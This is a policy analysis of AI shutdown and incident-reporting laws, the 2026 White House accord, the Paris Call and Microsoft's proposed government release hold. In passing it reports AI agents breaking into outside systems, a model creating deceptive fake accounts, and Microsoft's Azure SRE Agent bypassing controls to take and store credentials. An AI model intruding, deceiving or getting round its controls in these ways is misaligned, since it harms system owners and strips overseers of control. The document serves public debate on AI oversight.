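California came close to requiring a brake two years before Smith's speech, when its legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Before training one, a developer would have needed the ability to promptly carry out a "full shutdown", which meant ending the training and stopping every copy under its control. Companies renting out large computing clusters would have needed the ability to shut down a customer's model. Smith described nearly the same arrangement to the BBC, with one brake at the developer and another in the cloud. The bill would also have given developers 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's attorney general.

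Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered models based on their size and cost. He wrote that smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous, and that regulating only the largest could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill's strict standards would apply to even a large model's most basic functions, regardless of whether the system was used in a high-risk setting. His veto message did not single out the shutdown requirement.

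Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower law without the shutdown requirement. It took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers of models above the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. A large developer that fails to report can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

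The law defines an incident narrowly. The definition covers a loss of control or a theft of model weights that causes death or injury, and harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law ties to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. It also covers a model deceiving its own developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The four intrusions Anthropic disclosed would apparently not have qualified, because they injured nobody and the company found no concealment. Mythos 5's deceptive fake accounts targeted an outside programmer, not the model's developer.

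New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating amendments that brought it closer to California's law. Large developers will have to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York does not require a shutdown mechanism either.

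Montana's Right to Compute Act, which became law in April 2025, requires deployers of AI that controls critical infrastructure to write a reasonable risk management policy that considers a recognised framework, such as NIST's. The bill's short title refers to "requiring shutdowns" of such infrastructure, but the enacted text does not require them. A sensible policy would include a way to return to human control, but the law does not require that either. Its main purpose is to limit the state's power to restrict the use of computers.

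Congress has repeatedly considered overriding state AI laws. By 30 September 2026 it had neither overridden them nor passed a substitute, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Microsoft called for a federal safety law in December, according to Constantin's *Microsoft says ‘AI is slipping beyond our control’, seeks a safety law* (2026).

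### Arguments against a compulsory shutdown

Newsom's complaint about SB 1047's targets also applies to Europe's approach, though the gap is the opposite one. Article 14 doesn't cover a powerful agent with no listed high-risk use, just as SB 1047 would not have covered a small model running a waterworks. A legislature could cover both by requiring a stop mechanism for dangerous uses and for the most capable models. That would address his concern about small models, but not his concern about burdening harmless uses of large ones.

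Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued in Fortune in August 2024 that SB 1047's "kill switch" would devastate open-source development, because programmers would hesitate to build on a model that someone else might delete. The bill's final wording largely met this objection by covering only copies under the developer's control, which left downloaded copies without a brake.

Li later helped lead the expert group that Newsom set up after the veto. Its June 2025 report recommended a system for reporting harmful incidents, and SB 53 followed. Incident reporting was easier to agree on than shutdowns, probably because it doesn't require lawmakers to decide in advance how a model should work.

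A compulsory stop could also cause the kind of accident it is meant to prevent if it halts a system that a hospital or power network depends on. SB 1047 would have required developers to consider disruption to critical infrastructure before a full shutdown, and the AI Act requires that a system can be stopped in a safe state. Both approaches are sound in principle, but neither text explains how to identify the safe state for a particular system, so inspectors would have to judge an engineer's plan for it.

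Another objection is that a law would add little because developers can already switch off their own servers. Knight Capital could have switched off its router too, but it had no procedure for doing so. Its failure also complicates the argument for regulation, because an SEC rule already required brokers to have controls that would block orders above preset limits, and the SEC found that Knight had broken it. The rule let the SEC punish the firm after the loss but did not produce a working brake. To be more effective, a shutdown law would probably need to require regular tests, as Microsoft proposed in 2023.

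President Trump's objection is about growth and competition with China. On 29 September 2026 he promised never to "stifle the growth" of AI and said that the United States was "leading by a lot" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). This objection is stronger against long delays to a model's release than against a stop mechanism, which a company can build while it develops the model. Most of the cost of a shutdown law would come from testing and paperwork, which burden small firms more.

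### The White House accord

Trump made that promise on the day he signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, came up with the idea and circulated the draft, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Nadella attended the lunch where the executives agreed to it, but Microsoft did not sign.

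The document is under 400 words. It asks companies for "robust internal controls", including controls to keep their models from hacking other systems in unintended ways. It also asks each company to have an internal team and an outside auditor examine the controls, and a board committee review the results. These controls might well include a brake, but none of the four points, as reported, requires one or requires a company to report an incident to the government or tell a victim.

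AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026) noted that the accord has no stated mechanism for holding companies liable. Trump called it "morally binding", while Musk said the executives had essentially agreed to "grading each other's homework". Eric Barbry, a French lawyer, told AFP that an audit would not stop incidents, but he thought companies could not just ignore such a code. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) might be able to enforce the accord, because it can act against companies that deceive consumers by breaking public promises. Duball pointed out that Trump left the FTC out when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI.

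There is a case for starting with self-regulation. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, called the framework in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation. The accord also allows that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. In early December the companies agreed on deadlines, which the original text lacked. They are to form safety teams, hire auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The accord's wording does not require a tested stop, though the technical controls may include one.

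### The Paris Call

Microsoft signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which President Emmanuel Macron of France presented on 9 November 2026, and Smith took part in the discussions. The text, available in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), commits developers to "fail-safe mechanisms to shut down model operations within their control". The commitment extends to training and to models that a company uses only internally, and it mentions restrictions and pauses as well as complete shutdowns.

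The Paris Call's shutdown commitment is close to the shutdown clause of SB 1047, and both cover only what the developer controls. OpenAI opposed that bill in 2024 but signed the Paris Call. SB 1047 would have let California's attorney general take a developer to court, whereas the Paris Call has no penalties, deadlines or required tests. A French safety group, CeSIA, complained that it lacked effective enforcement (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*).

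Its language on incidents is looser. The signatories commit in general terms to information sharing and early warning, but they only "recognize the value" of sharing timely information about serious cyber and AI control incidents between or among companies and governments. That passage does not mention victims. Governments also promise confidential channels for whistleblowers, which could reveal problems before they qualify as incidents. According to Duball, The New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before one of its models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

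Stanciuc counted six countries and ten companies among the signatories. The Dutch government's list also includes Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but omits the company Sakana AI. The declaration remained open to new signatories, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı*, which would explain the extra countries. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Only OpenAI and Anthropic signed both the Paris Call and the White House accord, so neither document commits Google or Meta to being able to shut a model down.

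### Telling the people whose systems an agent entered

Smith compared notice to victims with data breach rules, but those rules put the duty on the organisation responsible for the personal data rather than on the AI developer. Under the EU's data protection law, that organisation generally has 72 hours to report a breach to the regulator, and must tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. If an AI agent breaks into a hospital's records, the duty falls on the hospital, which may not know about the intrusion, while the developer may have the only clear log of it. American state data breach laws also centre on personal information, so they would not normally apply to an agent that slips malicious code into a software project.

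The law on car accidents is a closer match. In California, a driver who hits a parked car must find the owner or leave a note. The driver knows about the damage first and has a reason to keep quiet, so the law makes it an offence not to report it.

AI developers have a similar reason to keep quiet. According to Duball, the plaintiffs in a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident allege a breach of California's computer access law and argue that the model's autonomy is no defence. Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Voluntarily notifying a victim could give them evidence for a lawsuit, so this is the duty companies are least likely to take on by themselves. Lawmakers could reduce this deterrent by lowering penalties for companies that give prompt notice, while still letting victims claim for the actual damage.

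A notice law would need a low threshold, because the owner of a system can judge better than the intruder whether an entry was serious. If the victims are unknown, as with people who downloaded a malicious package, the developer could post a warning through the repository. If a public notice would reveal an unrepaired weakness, the developer could tell the owner privately and publish the details later.

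### Which duties are law in December 2026

| Law | Who must comply | Stop | Incident report | Notice to the owner of a breached system | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers, with supporting duties for deployers | Yes, to a safe state | Within 2, 10 or 15 days | No | 2 December 2027 for listed uses; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Developers | No specific duty | Without undue delay | No | August 2025; fines possible from August 2026 |
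| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | No | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | No | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | No | Within 72 hours | No | 1 January 2027 |
| Montana, Right to Compute Act | Deployers of AI that controls critical infrastructure | No, only a risk management policy | No | No | 2025 |

Of Smith's three duties, only incident reporting already binds frontier developers, in the European Union and California. California's reporting rule would not have covered most of the incidents that alarmed people in 2026. The European Union has also enacted a duty to provide a way to stop AI systems, but it will not apply to AI in critical infrastructure until December 2027. None of these laws requires a developer to tell a system's owner that the developer's AI agent has broken into it.

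## A government power to hold back a model, and Microsoft's interest in it

On 8 December 2026, Smith asked Congress for a law that would let the US government delay or forbid the release of an AI model it considers too dangerous. This power, a release hold, would act earlier than an emergency brake, which interrupts a model that is already running. Smith made the request in a blog post that accompanied Microsoft's 65-page policy paper, *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026). He wanted Congress to pass a bipartisan law in the first half of 2027.

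In October, Smith called government sign-off on frontier models the most important of his three measures, but reports differed on how firmly he was asking for it. In December, he asked that the government have "explicit legal authority" to "halt and delay" a release, according to KBY Technologies' *Microsoft AI Safety Can't Wait*. Holding back a model could prevent harm that an emergency brake could not undo, but only if tests reveal the danger before release.

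Smith's tone was also darker than in Dublin. He wrote that AI "is slipping beyond our control" and pointed to a surge in cyberattacks, according to ABC News' *Microsoft president warns AI is 'slipping beyond our control'* (2026). Attacks and outages over the previous month, some linked to AI agents, had disrupted government agencies, banking, travel and communications. Smith also warned that an AI catastrophe could disrupt the food supply and the financial system in 2027, and said American lawmakers seemed "resigned" to some kind of accident, according to The Irish Times' *AI catastrophe could disrupt food supply, financial system in 2027* (2026). The attacks support his case for better defences more directly than his case for a hold, because a hold would have helped only if the attackers used models that would have failed a government test.

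### The five proposals

Giella (2026), in *Microsoft warns AI companies can’t be trusted to police themselves*, listed the five steps that Microsoft wants lawmakers to take: legal limits on the most dangerous capabilities, government evaluation of frontier models, customer checks by cloud providers, preparation for AI incidents, and international collaboration.

Smith named two uses of AI that he would ban private companies from pursuing. The first is AI designed to break encryption. The second is autonomous recursive self-improvement with unlimited computing power, in which AI systems build ever more capable AI systems without meaningful human oversight. A law would need to word both bans more tightly. Cryptographers find weaknesses in encryption by trying to break it, so they would need an exemption. No company has unlimited computing power, so the second ban, read literally, would not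 apply to any company.

The policy paper is more cautious than the post. In the paper's executive summary, Microsoft calls for an "evidence-based conversation" about whether to put the most dangerous capabilities off limits. The company also proposes boundaries for AI that does AI research, which would tighten as the systems become more autonomous and capable. Research directed by people could continue.

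Smith also wanted lawmakers to consider limiting how much computing power private companies use at the frontier. He went further on CNBC, suggesting that by 2029 or 2030 the most advanced computing might belong "in a national lab" rather than with companies like his, according to Constantin. Goldman (2026), in *Microsoft calls for urgent action to legally restrict AI before a 'crisis'*, considered it a significant shift for a Big Tech company to question whether private businesses should have ultimate control of AI.

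The customer checks resemble those that banks must run to find out whose money they are handling. A cloud provider would have to identify anyone who obtains enough computing power to build a frontier model, or special access to a high-risk capability. It would also have to keep watching for signs of misuse and find out who ultimately controls the access, since a customer can hide behind an intermediary. These checks would support a release hold, because the government cannot hold back a model if it does not know that anyone is building it.

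To prepare for incidents, Microsoft wants governments and industry to repair software weaknesses faster, strengthen critical infrastructure and expand screening against biological threats. It also wants companies to be required to report defined critical incidents, and to have legal protection when they share near misses and warning signs. Apart from the know-your-customer rules, incident reporting is the part of the plan closest to what Smith asked for in October. KBY Technologies relayed a report that the paper gives companies 72 hours to report an incident after confirming it. The executive summary does not mention notifying victims, which Smith had also wanted.

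For the last step, Microsoft wants countries to make their tests compatible, so that one government can accept another's results. It also wants them to agree on minimum customer checks and name national contacts for severe incidents. Smith modeled this on aviation, where countries share safety standards. He thought cooperation between the United States and China was especially necessary.

### How a release hold would work

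Government tests would come first. Microsoft wants to make them compulsory before release at the "true frontier", where a model's capabilities may be new and people understand its risks less well. The executive summary gives no measure of that frontier, such as the computing thresholds in European and Californian law. A relative definition keeps up with the technology, but a developer needs to know early whether the rule will apply to its next model. Such a definition could also miss a company that reaches the same dangerous capability six months later, when the frontier has advanced. Microsoft expects capabilities to spread this way, and wants governments to use the time before they do to protect the systems they could be used to attack.

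Accounts differ on which open-weight models Microsoft wants to exempt. Constantin reported that Microsoft wants to leave them all out, to spare smaller developers rules they can't meet. KBY Technologies described an exemption for smaller companies and for open-weight models below the frontier. The narrower exemption makes more sense, because a developer cannot recall weights it has published, so a hold before release matters most for an open-weight model at the frontier.

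Developers would test their own models, qualified outsiders would assess them independently, and the government would examine the most consequential risks, for which its expertise and sensitive data are especially useful. Governments would also set the standards for safety and robustness. Microsoft wants governments to build on methods companies already use but keep control of the important decisions.

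The standard for the hold is harder to write. Smith described a model "deemed too dangerous". A test can measure how often a model breaks into a practice network, but it cannot determine how much of that ability the public should tolerate in return for the model's benefits. Congress would have to decide that or tell an agency how to decide it. In the executive summary, Microsoft does not name the agency that would decide.

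It does describe a range of measures, starting with the mildest. Officials could ask a developer for more information, tests or safeguards, or attach conditions to how it deploys the model. If that were not enough, they could restrict access to computing power or allow "stronger public control". A developer whose model has a fixable weakness might therefore never face a full hold. The more severe measures would also let the government act before a model was ready for release, which matters if the danger comes from the company's own use of the model.

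A hold also needs a way to end. The law could make it expire after a fixed period unless officials justified an extension, or keep it in force until the developer passed another test. An expiry date would protect the developer from a slow agency, but it could also allow a dangerous model to be released before the agency had acted. "Halt and delay" could describe either arrangement.

Smith wants the courts to handle appeals, according to a summary of his post that KBY Technologies relayed from The Next Web. Judges could check whether the agency had followed its rules and had evidence for its decision. But a frontier model can lose its lead within months, so a developer might win only after the model had lost much of its value. A law could require a quick hearing, held partly in private if the evidence explained how to misuse the model. Judicial review would also favor developers, because they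 have every reason to challenge a hold, while members of the public would rarely know enough to challenge a decision to release a dangerous model.

### What became of the emergency brake

The December paper still includes the brake, under its older name. For "high-consequence systems", Microsoft wants an "externally controlled safety brake" that can pause, isolate or terminate unauthorised activity. It calls the brake a "tested backstop", which brings back the testing from its 2023 plan, and it keeps Nadella's rule that controls belong outside the model. Isolation is a useful addition because cutting an agent off from other systems, without deleting anything, also preserves the evidence of what it did.

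Every agent would have its own identity, an accountable owner, a defined purpose and permissions limited to its task. An organisation that followed this rule would have the list of agents it needs to find and stop a whole group of faulty ones.

The word "unauthorised" leaves out harm that an agent can do within its permissions. "Externally controlled" means at least control from outside the model, but it could also mean control by a regulator or a cloud company, which might then overrule the operator. Smith's own phrase, "independently enforceable safety brakes", is ambiguous in the same way.

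A release hold cannot replace the brake, because the incidents behind Smith's Dublin speech happened during tests, and a developer can still run a held-back model internally. A model that passes every test can also go wrong once a customer connects it to other systems. Tom Northrup is the founder of Human First AI, and Giella also describes him as a senior Microsoft architect. He argued that laws for tech giants won't protect a company unless a person is in command of what its AI may do.

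### The government stops of June 2026

The US government had already held back two companies' models in 2026 without a law written for the purpose. In June the Commerce Department used export-control law to force Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide, citing a cybersecurity risk. Smith told Nolan that officials first asked Anthropic to take Fable off the market, and that when the company refused, they found their only regulatory tool was an export control. Anthropic withdrew the models in the United States as well, which Smith thought had been the government's aim. Fable 5 came back online in early July.

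This was a recall rather than a hold before release, because Anthropic had already released the models. It had the same drawback as an emergency stop with no safe state. A British lawmaker complained that hospitals and researchers had lost access to crucial technology overnight. A hold avoids that harm because nobody depends on the model yet.

The government's treatment of OpenAI was closer to what Smith later proposed. According to *The Government Boot Is Coming Down on AI* (Wright, 2026), OpenAI had planned a staggered release of GPT-5.6. After weeks of talks, the national cyber director's office and the White House science office asked the company to postpone the general release. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also reportedly phoned Altman to advise against even a limited launch until other agencies had signed off. OpenAI started with a small group of testers, effectively let the administration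 decide who could join them and when, and then scheduled the public launch for 9 July.

A June executive order had set up a voluntary review of models before release and explicitly avoided a licensing system. Officials then handled OpenAI and Anthropic differently, only weeks apart, and published no standard for either case. They also did not disclose who counted as a "trusted partner" with early access, or which models they would examine next. Critics said the policy looked like licensing without legislation. Legal experts doubted that the action against Anthropic would have survived a court challenge, because Congress had not designed export controls for widely available models that customers use over the internet.

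Smith called this "regulation without transparent or complete rules". He supported the decision to act on Fable and thought that frontier models needed assessment before release, but he wanted the government to have better tools. "Without rules, businesses can't plan," he said. In December he praised the administration for having intervened "informally in the market" to make laboratories delay releases or do more testing. This was largely consistent with his position in July, when he had objected to the lack of rules and not to the intervention. Praise was also tactful if he hoped President Trump would sign a bill.

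A statute could provide a firm legal basis and published criteria for holding back a model. It would help other countries less, because their access to American models would still depend on a decision in Washington. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, called the Anthropic episode a lesson about relying too heavily on a few providers.

### Whether Smith changed his mind

In February 2026, Smith told the India AI Impact Summit that AI companies didn't need laws to do the right thing, according to Hersey (2026), in *Microsoft president says AI firms know the right thing to do*. He was talking about areas such as child safety and the future of work. He had been asking for laws on the most capable models since 2023, when Microsoft proposed licensing them, so his statement in December that the industry "will not save itself" was not a complete reversal.

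In June, Smith was mainly offering reassurance. Graduating students had been booing speakers who promoted AI, and he responded with an essay of about 3,100 words. Day (2026) reported in *Microsoft Has an Answer to Anti-AI Boos From the Class of 2026* that Smith argued AI should enhance people rather than replace them and would spread through the economy more slowly than its boosters predicted. The Next Web complained in *Microsoft’s president responds to the AI backlash with a 3,000-word essay* (2026) that he had offered no policy changes.

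Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reported that, in the same month, Anthropic suggested the world might benefit from slower AI development if Anthropic's global peers agreed and somebody could enforce the agreement. Smith had little patience with such ideas, and in Axios' *Microsoft's Brad Smith on AI-era jobs* (2026) he told anyone who wanted a global treaty to slow AI down to "take your foot off the accelerator yourself".

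This remark is much harder to reconcile with what Smith said in December. He argued then that AI companies cannot effectively regulate themselves while competing for customers, and that the technology sector had created a system that "no one within it controls". If so, a company that slows down alone may just lose business to those that don't, which is presumably why Anthropic had wanted its peers to agree first. Smith praised Anthropic's voluntary waiting period and OpenAI's support for new safety standards, but called such steps insufficient. He seems to have changed his mind about how much one company's restraint can achieve. But he still did not support a general slowdown, which is a much bigger measure than holding back one dangerous model.

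Changed circumstances explain much of the rest. Smith told Nolan in early July that frontier models needed assessment before release, three weeks before Anthropic began disclosing its intrusions, so the rogue agents were not the first cause. The June stops are a more likely influence, because they had shown that the government would hold back a model with or without a suitable law, which gave companies a reason to prefer written rules. The intrusions made his case more urgent, as did the attacks and outages later in the year.

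In November 2023, Smith saw no existential threat from AI "over the next decade", according to Global News, but he still wanted safety brakes to "solve this problem before the problem arrives". In 2026 he was again asking for precautions, but he now thought the problem had arrived.

### Microsoft's conduct and its commercial interest

In *Microsoft doesn't follow the AI safety rules it just pitched to Congress*, Endicott (2026) accused the company of "glaring double standards". Microsoft's own rules lend the charge some support, because they let its executives make the final decision on releasing a model. According to KBY Technologies, the December paper cites a 2026 failure in which Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent, which helps keep cloud services running, bypassed controls to obtain and store credentials. KBY Technologies was relaying a report from The Next Web and had not confirmed the detail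 itself.

There is not yet a government hold for Microsoft to obey, and disclosing its own agent's failure would count in its favour. The failure also supports its argument that companies need outside supervision. But without waiting for Congress, Microsoft could, for example, promise to delay any model that a government evaluator judged too dangerous, and publish the results of tests on its own brakes. Such promises would require some sacrifice from Microsoft and make it easier to tell whether it is proposing a safety policy or lobbying.

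Endicott also wrote that the plan looked like "pulling up the ladder on smaller rivals". The hold would mostly spare small companies, because it would apply only to frontier models. But a small company that caught up with the leaders would have to pay the full cost of the tests, and could absorb a delay less easily than an established company. The law could reduce this problem by having the government pay for its own tests and by setting a deadline for results.

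A hold might also affect Microsoft less than the leading model developers. The models the government stopped in June came from Anthropic and OpenAI. Nadella complained to engineers in July that it made no economic sense for only two companies to have "token capital" while "everybody else is renting it", according to Quartz (2026). A rule that slowed Anthropic and OpenAI could help Microsoft's own models catch up. But Microsoft also sells access to other developers' models, so it would lose business whenever the government held one back.

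The customer checks suit Microsoft more clearly. It planned about $190 billion of capital investment in 2026, much of it in data centres and other infrastructure, and it says it already checks customers on Foundry, its service for building with AI models. A smaller cloud company would have to build a similar system and spread the cost over far fewer customers. A cloud provider could also learn a good deal from the checks about customers that compete with it in AI. To help smaller providers, Microsoft says large ones should share their tools with them. A law could forbid providers to use information from the checks for anything else.

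Microsoft also has a less suspicious commercial motive. After the Anthropic withdrawal, Smith said that foreign customers would not buy American AI services unless they were confident of "continuity of supply", and clear rules would help Microsoft to reassure them. The national laboratory Smith proposed, if built, would take the most advanced computing away from companies like Microsoft, though Microsoft might hope to supply some of the equipment or services. These interests are a reason to examine the details of any bill without taking Microsoft's word for them, especially the definition of the frontier and the cost of the checks, but they don't settle whether a release hold is a good idea.

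### Abuse, delay and the prospects in Congress

A government could use a release hold to punish a company it dislikes, which is a realistic worry in the United States. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, as Quartz noted. Anthropic called the label legally unsound and challenged it in court. The power to hold back Anthropic's next model would have given officials an even stronger means of pressure.

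Secrecy would make abuse harder to detect. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reports that by September, federal agencies faced a lawsuit amid allegations that the administration could be using its AI testing framework to hide corruption. It also reports that critics complained the agencies had revealed very little about how they tested frontier models. Some secrecy is unavoidable, since a full account of a test for dangerous abilities could help people misuse them. But the government could still publish its criteria, the length of each hold and a general reason for it.

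Smith acknowledged that agencies might lack skilled staff, move slowly or fall under the influence of the companies they regulate. He proposed more public investment, objective regulators and judicial review. Investment would help with staff and speed, but calling for "objective regulators" doesn't explain how to keep them objective. A fixed term for the agency's head, or a rule against moving straight from the agency to an AI company, would be more concrete.

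OpenAI paused the release of its latest models over safety concerns in October, but Michael Sentonas, president of the security company CrowdStrike, argued that slowing down would not address the core security problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Paused The Release Of Its Latest Models Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He has a point, because a delay is useful only if somebody uses the time to repair weak systems or improve the model's safeguards. A hold could even harm security by denying the people who fix software flaws a good tool for finding them. Officials could avoid this by letting trusted defenders use the model first, as long as they published how they chose those defenders.

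Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, supported the argument that a slowdown would help China. A short hold on a single dangerous model would help China much less than a general slowdown, but repeated or open-ended holds could have much the same effect as one. Smith hopes China will take part in common standards, which is one response to this concern, but he asked Congress to act in the first half of 2027 and an international agreement could take much longer.

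Microsoft's rivals gave the plan partial support. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, responded that there was "broad consensus building" for mandatory testing, human oversight and federal legislation, and offered to help. Amodei wanted stricter rules than Smith, including a compulsory waiting period before some deployments and evaluators working inside AI companies with "employee-like access". OpenAI supported independent testing and incident reporting, and Altman had proposed in November that safeguards increase as AI passed successive capability thresholds. But OpenAI was more cautious than Anthropic about giving the government more power to block a model, according to Giella.

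Support for testing is therefore much broader than agreement on what should follow a failed test. The Trump administration opposes AI regulation, and a bipartisan bill would probably face a veto, according to KBY Technologies, which cites The Next Web's account of a Financial Times report. Without a new law, officials who wanted to stop a dangerous model would have to rely on the informal pressure and export controls they used in June.
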